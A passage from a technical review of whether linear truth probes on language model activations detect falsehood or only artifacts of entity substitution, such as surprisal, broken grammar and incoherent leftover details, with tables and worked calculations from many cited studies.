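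3. Keep only the false candidates whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true sentence.
4. Draw one of these at random, with a preference for lower perplexity.

For the last step, they rescale each candidate's perplexity PP(*c*) to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values among all candidates, and turn the result into a probability:

NormPP(*c*) = (PP(*c*) − min PP) / (max PP − min PP)

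*P*(*c*) = e^(−NormPP(*c*)) / Σ e^(−NormPP(*c′*))

The sum covers the candidates that passed the cutoff. Before drawing one, the program narrows them to the ten most probable and then to the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability.

The cutoff affects which false candidate is chosen more than the weights do. Suppose the perplexities of all candidates range from 19 to 219, and two false candidates pass the cutoff with 19 and 22. Their rescaled values are 0 and 0.015, which give weights of 1 and 0.985. The program is therefore almost equally likely to choose either one. For tantalum, the original dataset had the false symbol "Cs", and the new procedure with Llama 2-7B produced "Tm".

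Servedio and colleagues used Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on all topics but one and tested it on the topic left out. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy at the layer where the probe did best on the original set.

| Test set | Training set | Llama 2-7B, layer 16 | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.83 | 0.71 |
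| Matched on perplexity | Original | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Matched on perplexity | Matched on perplexity | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Answers the model generated | Answers the model generated | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The original set's averages include a topic of scientific facts, which the matched set leaves out because ChatGPT had written those statements. Without that topic, the original set's averages are 0.83 and 0.72, so leaving it out doesn't explain the drop.

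The probes therefore lost some accuracy but kept most of their advantage over guessing. In the matched set, false statements often had lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that only tracked perplexity would have done badly. Accuracy varied widely by topic. With Llama 2-7B, accuracy on cities was about 0.92 on the original set and between 0.89 and 0.93 on the matched set. On animals, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58 for the probe trained on original statements and to 0.63 for the one trained on matched statements. The matched set has only 116 sentences about animals, compared with 1,008 in the original, so its two accuracy figures for animals are imprecise.

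For the generated answers, Servedio and colleagues asked each model every trivia question ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were right. Across the five layers they tested, average probe accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.59 for both models, where guessing would give about 0.5.

The probes may have failed partly because true and false answers were now equally natural, which left no substitution artifacts to detect. But a model that answers a question correctly only half the time may not encode the correct answer, which would leave little information about truth for a probe to find. Servedio and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the trivia questions are more varied than the templates. Their experiment changed all of these things together, so it can't separate their effects.

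### Whether matching removes the truth as well

Matching true and false names on surprisal may remove the signal that a truth probe should detect. A model that has learned who guards the gates of heaven gives Mary Quant a low probability partly for that reason. If an experimenter accepts only false names that the model gives the same probability as the true one, then either the model hasn't learned the fact or something else raises the false name's probability.

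Servedio and colleagues' cutoff shows how strict this can be. Suppose a true statement and a false one have ten tokens each and differ only in the last word or name. The false one's perplexity must be less than 1.1 times the true one's, so its probability must be more than 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39%, of the true one's. This requires the model to give the right answer a probability below about 0.72. The matched set therefore excludes the facts the model is surest of, and the probe may lose some of its accuracy there because it is tested on facts the model knows less well.

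The same cutoff would exclude almost no swaps in long passages. In the 400-token example, the name Mary Quant raises the perplexity by less than 4%, so the passage would pass easily. Matching on the perplexity of the whole passage would therefore leave the improbable name for the probe to detect. For long passages, matching on the surprisal of the name itself makes more sense.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect truth and surprisal to be linked. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute. Some examples replace the correct attributes with random ones, so a false attribute is not especially rare or a worse fit for the subject. Each example contains two claims that are usually both reliable or both unreliable, so a model can predict the second attribute better if it infers whether the first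 was true and carries that information forward. Models trained in this world develop a linear separation between true and false. Their only evidence about the first claim is whether its attribute is the one they learned to expect, so here they detect a false claim by its surprising word.

Yu and colleagues found a similarly close link in real models. They trained probes to recognize correct answers, always with the same labels, but varied the training questions. One kind of probe was trained on questions where the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and the other on questions where the wrong answer had the higher probability. They tested both on the same new questions about science, social bias and safety. On all three sets, the first kind picked correct answers more often than a baseline that chose the answer with the highest average log probability. The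 second kind did worse than that baseline.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one labeled as the positive example. Despite having no correct answers in their training data, these probes identified correct answers on new questions and beat the baseline on the science and safety sets. A probe that has learned only which answers the model rates as more probable can therefore look like a detector of correct answers. But when the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability, it may also represent that answer as correct, so these experiments can't show whether the probes tracked probability or the model's mistaken representation of the facts.

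Success on a matched set is therefore easier to interpret than failure. A probe that still works after a strict match can't be relying on surprisal alone. If a probe fails, it may have relied on surprisal, or the match may have removed the facts that the model knew.

An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by matching on less. One option is to match only on general frequency, for example by choosing substitutes about as famous as the original. This preserves the effect of knowing the answer, but it also allows John Wayne as the guardian of the gates of heaven, because he is famous enough. A better option is to match on *g*, the probability from a model that lacks the fact, which would allow Saint Paul but exclude John Wayne.

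It is hard to find a model that hasn't learned the fact but has learned everything else well. For a recent event, a model trained before the event might work. For older facts, the experimenter could use a smaller model that fails the question in a closed-book test. But a smaller model may also be worse at predicting which names fit the sentence, and it may have partly learned the fact even if it can't produce the answer.

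Another approach is to cancel the unwanted effects by subtraction. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measure how probable a claim is after a prompt that introduces a factual statement and after one that introduces a non-factual statement. Their score is the difference:

evidence = log *q*(claim | factual) − log *q*(claim | non-factual)

A rare name lowers both terms, so much of its effect should cancel in the difference between them. On true and false English statements, perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.72, and a score based on this difference had an AUROC of 0.78. The averages over eight languages were 0.64 and 0.69. Canceling shared effects such as word frequency therefore did not remove the signal of truth, and seems to have made it slightly clearer. However, the method uses the model's output probabilities, so it does not show what a probe on the model's activations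 would do.

Experimenters could also try to make the true passages as odd as the false ones, but a probe might then fail because the model no longer separates true from false in such text. Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order and translated statements, and trained new probes on each altered set. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on the unaltered True-False statements had AUROCs of at least 0.96, and AUROC fell as average perplexity rose.

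Finally, one can keep the text fixed and change the model's training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applies truth probes to ordinary models and to models trained to accept a false fact. Since both get the same sentences, the text's general rarity can't explain a difference in the probe's scores. In one comparison of text formats, though, false statements also scored high on the unmodified model, so the probes may not have transferred well to that format.

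Training a model on a false fact also makes the false name more probable, so a probe that tracks surprisal would change its score too. To separate truth from surprisal, experimenters need passages whose context makes a false name more probable than the true one, as von Klinski and colleagues' prompts do for short answers.

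## Wrong types, broken grammar and other fluency cues

The type-swap policy can replace Saint Peter with "September" as the guard of the gates of heaven. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can still see that "guarded by September" is wrong, because a month can't guard anything. Other swaps leave the wrong article in front of a name, or part of the old name behind. A probe that detects such faults can pick out swapped passages even if the model never learned the facts they contradict.

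### How a swap breaks a sentence

The most obvious fault is a mismatch of type, as in "guarded by the United Nations", where an organization replaces a person. Most policies avoid this by drawing a substitute of the same type, but the types are broad. "Location" covers both countries and villages, so a same-type swap can produce "the village of Taiwan". "Number" covers both counts and measurements, and Longpre and colleagues list an altered passage in which the 3.2 million farmers in the United States became "1000 sq metres farmers". If the software tags a bare year as a number, a count can become "1995 farmers", which is grammatical but lacks the comma that a count would often have.

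Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, used the same five types and found similar problems. In a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving, their program replaced the answer with "Heartbreak Hotel". They also tried more realistic substitutes from AmbigQA, a dataset that lists the valid answers to different readings of one question. These substitutes don't always have the same form as the original answer. In "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", a sentence about an American football team, replacing "1995" with "1936" keeps the grammar intact, but replacing it with the alternative answer "76th season" would give "the 76th season Bills".

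Chen and colleagues tested whether a question-answering model gives a valid alternative answer more often than a random entity. When they replaced the old answer in every passage, the model gave the replacement 63% of the time if it was the AmbigQA alternative and 65% of the time if it was a random entity. They suggest that the mismatched form may partly explain why the valid answers had no advantage.

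Swaps can also leave articles, pronouns and prepositions that don't fit the new entity. If "Sri Lanka" replaces "Maldives" after "the", the result is "the Sri Lanka". If the substitute includes its own article, the result is "the the Netherlands". A man's name may replace a woman's while "she" and "her" stay in the next sentence. Dates come in many formats, so "on April 6, 1917" can turn into "on September" or "on 1936".

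Even alias substitution, which is supposed to preserve the facts, can introduce errors. One of Longpre and colleagues' passages begins "The His Airness River is a 251-kilometre long river". The question was what lies east of the Jordan River, and the answer was the country of Jordan. The software apparently matched "Jordan" to the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose nickname is "His Airness", and it also changed the river's name. This passage would be a poor choice for an edited but true control because it is neither fluent nor true. Longpre and colleagues collected these examples from cases where the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one, so such faults are probably less common in the dataset as a whole.

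These faults can also distort experiments other than probing. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, call entity substitution the most popular way to test how systems handle conflicting knowledge. They cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that substitution can also affect the passage's grammar, and warn that a system may then do worse because of the grammar rather than the conflict.

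### What human graders noticed

Longpre and colleagues asked people to grade 80 to 100 passages from Natural Questions for each policy. For fluency, graders decided whether the new answer fit the passage grammatically. For correctness, they highlighted the words that answered the question, and the researchers compared these with the intended answer.

| Version of the passage | Grammatical | Grader found the intended answer |
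|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 91% |
| Popularity | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | 86% | 80% |
| Corpus | 84% | 82% |
| Type-swap | 16% | Not measured |

The fluency question covered only grammatical fit. "Guarded by John Wayne" is grammatical, so the 98% for popularity substitution doesn't show whether the substitutes were plausible or matched the rest of the passage. The high score may also be partly due to the choice of entities. In their popularity experiment, Longpre and colleagues replaced only people, whose names rarely need an article. If the graded passages came from the same set, popularity substitution might do worse on dates and numbers.

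Only 16% of type-swaps passed as grammatical, although many, such as "guarded by the United Nations", break no rule of grammar. Graders probably counted some glaring mismatches of type as ungrammatical.

Alias substitution scored about as low as corpus substitution, and with samples this small the two-point gap could easily be chance. Since an alias normally leaves the passage true, much of the damage to fluency seems to come from the substitution itself, whether or not it introduces a falsehood.

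Longpre and colleagues suggest that more specific answer types would improve fluency. A program that distinguished villages from countries, or counts from areas, would avoid some of the mismatches above, but it would still have to correct articles and pronouns.

### Where mismatches enter an automatic pipeline

To build their 2026 dataset, Ju and colleagues still replaced entities with random others of the same automatically tagged type, and each step can introduce faults.

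1. **Tag the names.** With spaCy, the program gives each name in the passage one of eight types. Cities and countries share a type, and so do dates and lengths of time, so "three years" can replace "1858". Nationalities share a type with religious and political groups, which could turn "the French army" into "the Republicans army".
2. **Match the answer to a tagged name.** The program looks for an identical name. If there is none, it accepts a name that contains the answer or is contained in it, with at least three characters in common. Failing that, it accepts a name that overlaps at least half of the answer. The name it replaces may therefore be longer or shorter than the answer.
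3. **Draw a random substitute.** It must have the same type and a roughly similar length. Nothing in this step checks the number, gender or format of the new name.
4. **Replace every occurrence, ignoring capitals.** The program works on strings of characters and doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations. Ju and colleagues mention no check for word boundaries. Without one, replacing "Oman" would also alter "woman" and "Roman".
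5. **Filter the results.** Six rules confirm, for example, that the new name is present and that the passage has changed.

Step 2 can leave part of the original name behind if spaCy doesn't tag all of it. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, "Kiyomori" replaces "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared at Lourdes. The program replaced the whole name here, but if spaCy had tagged only "Bernadette Soubirous", the passage would have read "Saint Kiyomori".

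Step 4 can damage longer names that contain the answer. When "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago" in a passage about the singer and actor David Soul, the Chicago White Sox became "the Amritsar White Sox". In another example, the new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the printed passage still calls the rufiyaa the currency of "the Maldives". Either the replacement failed or the table contains an error.

Ju and colleagues checked 200 random passages from the SQuAD half of the dataset, and all of them passed. To pass, a passage had to contain the new name, no longer contain the old one, differ from the original, and be between half and twice the original's length. The passage about "1000 sq metres farmers" would meet all four conditions. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't measure grammar or naturalness, so their 100% isn't comparable with Longpre and colleagues' 84%.

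### How models register such faults

Models respond to mismatched types in their answers. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, T5 mostly did not follow the passage. On questions whose answers had occurred in its training, at least 83% of the responses that matched either the original answer or the replacement gave the original. A linear probe can use the mismatch only if a weighted sum of the activations can detect it.

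In an early study of this kind, *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) examined three older 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. At every layer, they fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the activations from 1,000 ordinary English sentences. They then compared how far the activations from faulty and correct sentences fell outside that curve.

In RoBERTa, the layer at which a fault stood out depended on its kind:

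| Kind of fault | Example | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | From layers 3–4 |
| Impossible combination | "Amanda was respected by some picture" | Mostly from layer 9 |
| Unlikely event | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | At no layer |

In BERT and XLNet, only wrong word forms stood out. Type-swaps resemble the sentence about the picture, while many same-type swaps are more like the one about the sheriffs. But the bell-curve method can miss information that a model has. On the set of sentences that includes the sheriffs, it did no better than chance, even though RoBERTa's output favored the more typical word 94% of the time. A probe trained on labeled examples might have found the difference.

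Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe of this kind on more recent models. It learned to separate ordinary sentences from versions altered by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighboring words. The researchers' main aim was to study grammar, but this training data in effect produced an edit detector.

The probe also detected grammatical errors that did not come from random editing. Across six models, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.97 for nouns that disagreed with the word before them, as in "that grocery stores", and between 0.78 and 0.93 for mismatched pronouns, as in "The cats licked itself". Entity swaps leave similar errors in articles and pronouns. Transfer was stronger in the other direction, where probes trained on a benchmark of grammatical errors separated the randomly edited sentences from the originals with AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98. A probe can therefore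 learn to detect crude edits well without seeing any in training.

Wang and colleagues' probe did worse than the model's own probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. It would probably miss a false name that fits the sentence well.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used mass-mean probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They built one probe from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences with other errors. The probe counted as successful on a set if it clearly beat one trained on shuffled labels. Its success rate rose from 13% of the sets in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3-14B.

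Li and Kim also compared probes at different words. They found no signal just before the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, but found one at that word and at the end of the sentence. We would expect this pattern if a swapped name broke the grammar and the model carried a trace of the fault forward. But their test items were single sentences, and a truth probe may read an activation hundreds of tokens after the swap, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trace lasts that long.

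One of their controls helps separate grammar from the other artifacts. They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and average accuracy on new sentences fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. So even when swapped passages match the originals on surprisal, a probe may still detect their grammatical errors.

The other control used implausible sentences, in which the verbs had unsuitable subjects or objects. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 points on these, with individual models ranging from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. The grammar signal thus hardly depends on whether a sentence makes sense, so a probe could detect a misplaced article even in a passage whose claims are absurd.

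The direction for grammar is also mostly separate from those for other properties. Li and Kim tested grammar probes on sentences that differed in truth, plausibility or other qualities, such as how easy they are to picture. About 11% of these tests succeeded, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical errors. A probe could therefore in principle respond to truth and not to grammar.

### How much accuracy fluency alone can give

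The human ratings allow a rough estimate of how far broken grammar alone could take a probe. Graders accepted 84% of corpus-swapped passages and 98% of originals, so they found faults in 16% and 2%. Suppose a classifier labels every passage with a visible fault "swapped" and every other passage "original". On equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.98 = 0.57

The classifier detects 16% of the swapped passages and correctly classifies 98% of the originals. Its AUROC is only 0.57 because it gives both passages the same score in most pairs. The same calculation gives 0.50 for popularity substitution, 0.56 for alias substitution and 0.91 for type-swaps.

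The 57% figure is imprecise because it rests on only about 90 graded passages. The true share of faulty corpus swaps could plausibly be from 8% to 24%, which would put the accuracy between 53% and 61%. The calculation also assumes that the probe detects exactly the faults the graders noticed. A model may miss some of those faults, or respond to slight awkwardness that a person would let pass.

Even so, visible faults alone can't explain the 90% accuracy that Zhao and colleagues reported for their conflict probe. A classifier that relied only on visible faults would reach 90% only if they appeared in 82% of the swapped passages, which is nearly as often as they appear in deliberate nonsense.

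Even a weak cue can raise a probe's accuracy when combined with others. Suppose improbable names let a probe flag 60% of swapped passages and wrongly flag 20% of originals, for an accuracy of 70%. If grammatical faults occur independently of these flags, a probe that flags passages with either cue would be about 72% accurate. With ten independent cues, each as weak as the grammatical one, accuracy would reach 82%. Real cues overlap (a name of the wrong type is usually improbable too), so the actual gain would be smaller.

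A cue that adds little to accuracy can still cause serious errors on particular passages. Suppose falsehood moves the activation by a vector **v**, and a grammatical fault moves it by a vector **g** that is perpendicular to **v** and three times as long. Faults are 14 percentage points more common in swapped passages than in originals, so the weights of a mass-mean probe are −(**v** + 0.14**g**). A fluent false passage then loses |**v**|² from its score, while a true passage with a grammatical fault loses 0.14 × 9|**v**|², or 1.26|**v**|². The probe would score the true passage lower than the false one, even though only about one in six swapped passages had a visible fault.

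## Passages that no longer fit together after the swap

Even when a substitute has the right type and the grammar is sound, the rest of the passage still describes the old entity. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the American capital, producing "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". London is a city, as the sentence requires, but the monument is in Washington. ChatGPT, given this sentence and asked for the capital of the USA, answered Washington D.C. Xie and colleagues suggest that "USA" and "Washington Monument" still point so strongly to the old answer that they keep the model from giving the new one.

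This mismatch between the new entity and the details left over from the old one is the coherence artifact. Its three forms are contradictions, details associated with the old entity, and mentions of it that the program missed.

### How the old entity stays in the text

Some swaps make a passage contradict itself. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that counts fourteen casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead. If a program changes "fourteen" to "thirty", the numbers no longer add up. Dates can also conflict, for instance when a new year of death falls before the year of birth. A model can detect such faults without having learned anything about the event or the person.

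Other leftover details are logically compatible with the new name but associated with the old one. If a swap changes Washington to London but leaves a mention of the Washington Monument, the passage doesn't contradict itself and looks odd only to a reader who knows where the monument stands. Descriptions can have the same effect. Tighidet and colleagues mention "the greatest sprinter", which can still identify an athlete after a program has replaced the name. Their annotators made such phrases vaguer unless the text needed them.

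A program can also miss mentions of the old entity. Xie and colleagues replaced only exact matches of the answer, so a later "D.C." would have stayed in the text, and the passage would have mentioned two cities where the original had one. A missed mention also leaves the old answer in the model's input, so the model could copy it without having memorized it.

### Why a clash is hard to tell from a falsehood

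A model can detect a doubled article, as in "the the Netherlands", without knowing any geography. To detect the clash in the London sentence, it must have learned something about Washington, and a truth probe depends on much the same knowledge. If a probe works only on facts the model has learned, it probably isn't detecting broken grammar, because the grammar is equally broken when the model doesn't know the fact. But a model that knows little about Washington will probably miss both the clash and the false claim, so this check can't show which of the two the probe detects.

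Still, a model can represent that the details of a passage don't fit together without representing whether the labeled claim is true. We can distinguish the two by varying the named guard of the gates of heaven and the description separately. The "keys to the kingdom" belong to Saint Peter, while "apostle to the Gentiles" is a title of Saint Paul.

| Text | Claim about the guard | Name and description |
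|---|---|---|
| Saint Peter, keeper of the keys to the kingdom, guards the gates | True | Fit |
| Saint Paul, keeper of the keys to the kingdom, guards the gates | False | Clash |
| Saint Paul, apostle to the Gentiles, guards the gates | False | Fit |
| Saint Peter, apostle to the Gentiles, guards the gates | True | Clash |

Entity substitution produces only the first two rows. A probe that responds to the clash would separate those two rows perfectly, but it would give the last two the opposite of their correct labels.

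The last row also shows that a passage's truth can depend on which claim we ask about. Its claim about the guard is true, but its description of Peter is false. The London sentence makes two false claims, one about the capital and one about the monument's location. A probe might respond only to the claim about the monument. Such a probe arguably detects falsehood, but not the false claim the experimenter had in mind. It would fail on a passage that gets the capital wrong but every other detail about London right, as a careful liar's passage would.

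Details in a true passage can also seem not to belong together. For example, the nineteenth-century London Bridge now stands in Lake Havasu City, Arizona. A probe that relied on associations between names might score a sentence saying so as false.

Even when the two names are matched on surprisal, the new name can clash with the rest of the passage. Saint Paul is a far more plausible guard than Mary Quant, but the description that follows still belongs to Peter. Suppose a model gives "keeper of the keys to the kingdom" a probability of 0.06 after "Saint Peter" and 0.002 after "Saint Paul" (both numbers are invented). The surprisal of the phrase rises from 2.8 to 6.2 nats, although the program has not changed the phrase. Because the model reads from left to right, the clash would raise the surprisal of the name instead if the description came first.

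### One sentence compared with a long passage

"London is the capital of the USA" contains no other details for the name to clash with, so detecting the mismatch is nearly the same as judging the claim. But a model could detect that London is out of place because it associates the city with Britain, without having learned which city is the American capital. "New York is the capital of the USA" is also false but would not trigger that association. "London is not the capital of the USA" combines the same city and country but is true, so negated statements like those of Marks and Tegmark are a useful control.

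A long passage offers many more clues to a swap. The documents in MemoReason are mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and they average about 14 to 58 names, dates and numbers that a program could replace, depending on the theme. If only one is swapped, many of the others may still point to the old entity.

A simple model shows how quickly weak clues add up. Suppose *n* details clash with the new name, and each shifts the probe's score by half a standard deviation. If their random variation is independent and normally distributed, and the probe adds them together, then

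AUROC = Φ(0.5√*n* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One detail gives an AUROC of 0.64, four give 0.76, and sixteen give 0.92.

Suppose the false claim itself shifts the score by a full standard deviation, twice as much as any single detail. The claim alone then gives an AUROC of 0.76, the same as four details. Combining it optimally with sixteen details raises their AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.94, so a probe that used only the details would score almost as well as one that also used the claim. Real details overlap (the Washington Monument and the White House both suggest the same city), so adding more of them would raise the AUROC more slowly than this. But unlike the rise in perplexity, the mismatch becomes a stronger cue in longer passages, because more details conflict with the new name.

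### Substituted and generated passages

Xie and colleagues tested whether coherence changes how models answer. They first asked eight models questions without any document and had each model write a paragraph of background to support its answer. The comparison used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. They then made two kinds of passages that contradicted the model's answer:

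- **Substituted passages.** They replaced the answer in the model's own paragraph with a random entity of the same type.
- **Generated passages.** They chose a different answer of the same type and told ChatGPT to write realistic evidence for it, inventing whatever it needed.

In one generated passage, the town of Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It has the royal palace, the seat of government and numerous museums. All of this is false, but the details fit together because ChatGPT wrote them all for Néma.

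Xie and colleagues also dropped questions if a model changed its answer after reading its own paragraph, since its memory was apparently not firm. They used another language model to check that each paragraph and generated passage supported its intended answer. This checker was right on 99% of 200 examples they reviewed by hand. The models then chose between the remembered answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

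To measure how often a model keeps its old answer, they used the memorization ratio:

*M* = *f*ₘ / (*f*ₘ + *f*꜀)

Here *f*ₘ is the number of remembered answers and *f*꜀ is the number of answers that follow the conflicting passage. If a model gives 30 remembered answers, 60 that follow the passage and 10 "uncertain" ones, the ratio is 30/90, or 33%.

When a substituted passage was the only evidence, models often kept their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. Llama2-70B and Vicuna-33B kept them more often than the 7-billion-parameter versions of the same models. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater sensitivity to incoherent sentences. When the passage was generated instead, the models mostly gave the new answer.

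Related tests with more than one passage show how strong this effect can be. The table gives memorization ratios on PopQA when two passages both support the new answer, and when one supports the new answer and the other supports the model's remembered answer. When the remembered answer was wrong, the evidence for the new answer could include a real Wikipedia passage.

| Model | Two passages for the new answer | One passage for each answer |
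|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 51.7% |

All eight models nearly always followed the passages when they agreed with each other, but gave the answer they had memorized much more often when one passage supported it. A substituted passage partly resembles both conditions, because it states the new answer while its details still support the old one. ChatGPT's answer about the American capital may therefore come partly from the passage, since the monument it mentions is evidence for Washington.

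Coherence is probably not the only reason models respond differently to the two kinds of text. ChatGPT wrote the generated passages to argue for the new answer, while the substituted passages may mention it only in passing. Xie and colleagues also don't describe checking whether the substituted passages supported their new answers. In another test, they gave ChatGPT one passage for each answer. When they cut the generated passage down to a bare statement of the new answer, the share of new answers fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. A bare statement has no details that could clash, so the amount of supporting evidence must matter too.

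The prompt may also have encouraged the model to answer from memory. When all the evidence contradicted the model's memory, the prompt's instruction was to use the given information "and your knowledge", so a model that answered from memory was not ignoring its instructions.

Generated passages can be incoherent as well. When ChatGPT had to argue that the sport played at "EuroBasket 1953" was cycling, it wrote that the basketball tournament had also included a cycling race. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which models kept their remembered answer despite a generated passage supporting a different one. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense (black snow, for example), or the question itself suggested the remembered answer.

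*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tests methods for controlling which source a model uses, evaluating them separately on unaltered text, substitution-based conflicts and coherent conflicts. It notes that earlier work on the internal mechanisms mostly studied one type of conflict, such as substitution.

None of these experiments trained a truth probe, and a model's answers may not match what a probe would find. A model might follow the passage about Néma because the prompt asks it to, while its activations still represent the claim as false. It might also answer "Washington D.C." because of the monument, without representing the sentence about London as false. The closest evidence from probes comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a similar pattern on ConflictQA, the dataset that Xie and colleagues made from their generated passages. However, generated text has its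 own stylistic traces.

### Documents that mix real and invented names

A program could avoid many clashes by replacing everything consistently. Tighidet and colleagues did this for 100 documents, making ten versions of each. They replaced people, places and organizations with invented ones, such as a place called Velanthor, and changed the numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept sums correct and events in order, and linked tags made pronouns, nationalities and parts of names change together.

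Their measure is reasoning accuracy, the share of questions about a document that a model answers correctly. Three-quarters of the 1,200 questions require arithmetic, work with dates or some other inference, and the rest ask for facts that the text would state directly. The instructions told the models to use only the document. All nine models did worse when every entity was invented:

| Model | Real entities | All entities replaced | Drop in points |
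|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 |

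For seven of the models, Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the entities, from 10% to 90%. In six of them, accuracy was lowest at 50% or 80% replacement, then recovered by 0.42 to 0.87 points when every entity was invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.67% to 91.88% at 80% replacement and ended at 92.30%. The seventh model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, changed by only 0.07 points. If unfamiliar names were the only difficulty, accuracy should have kept falling as more entities were replaced.

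Tighidet and colleagues suggest that mixed documents add a second difficulty, because the text conflicts with what the model has learned about the remaining real entities. A fully invented document has no such conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.37 points of accuracy at full replacement. If unfamiliarity alone lowered accuracy in proportion to the share replaced, 80% replacement would lower it by 0.8 × 3.37, or 2.7 points. The actual loss was 3.8 points, so roughly 1.1 points could come from mixing real and invented entities. But the effect of unfamiliarity may not be proportional, and Tighidet and colleagues caution that the recoveries at full replacement establish neither statistical significance nor a cause.

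A standard swapped passage is also a mixture, but the program replaces only one entity, which puts the passage near the low end of MemoReason's scale. The substitute is also usually real. London has associations, such as Britain and the Thames, that can clash with the text, while the invented name Velanthor has none. MemoReason's rules also prevent many of the contradictions and missed mentions that a simpler program would leave. Swaps between real entities may therefore produce stronger clashes than MemoReason does.

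In another experiment, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Four models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about these documents matched the original fact only about 2% to 3% of the time. The models in Xie and colleagues' experiment returned to remembered answers much more readily, but those models were older, the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, and each question asked for a single fact that the model had already recalled. In MemoReason, a model may have learned both dates in a question without learning the number of years between them.

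## How probes trained on edited text do on text nobody edited

An experimenter can check whether a probe is an edit detector by testing it on false text that nobody edited, such as dates that people misremembered or details that a language model made up as it wrote. A truth probe should still score these errors lower than true text, but an edit detector should not, because there are no edits to detect.

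### What a transfer test measures

The earlier formula for a probe's average score was baseline + *a* · edited + *b* · false. With standard pairs, we can measure only *a* + *b*, because the false passage is always the edited one. In unedited text, "edited" is always 0, so the average scores of true and false text differ by *b* alone. Testing the same probe on standard pairs and unedited text therefore separates the two effects.

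The four example probes from before all separate original and swapped passages by 4 points. If the scores within each group vary normally with a standard deviation of 2, the probes have these AUROCs:

| Probe | *a* | *b* | Original and swapped passages | Unedited true and false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe | 0 | −4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Even mixture | −2 | −2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Edit detector | −4 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
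| Edit detector that slightly favors falsehoods | −5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

The calculation assumes that *b* and the spread of the scores are the same in unedited text, but they may not be. A swapped passage is supposed to contradict something the model has learned. When a model makes a mistake of its own, it may not know the right answer, which could leave a truth probe with nothing to detect (as with the generated answers that Servedio and colleagues tested). The topic, length, writer and share of false texts usually differ between edited and unedited text too. Any of these differences can make a probe do worse, so a failed transfer test doesn't prove that the probe was detecting edits.

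A probe that succeeds on unedited text may still not be detecting falsehood. Natural errors, like swapped names, can be improbable or clash with the surrounding text, so a probe that relies on surprisal may catch some of them without representing whether they are true. Success is better evidence that the probe doesn't rely on cues that come mostly from editing, such as a doubled article or a leftover piece of the old name.

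### Three tasks with natural and edited errors

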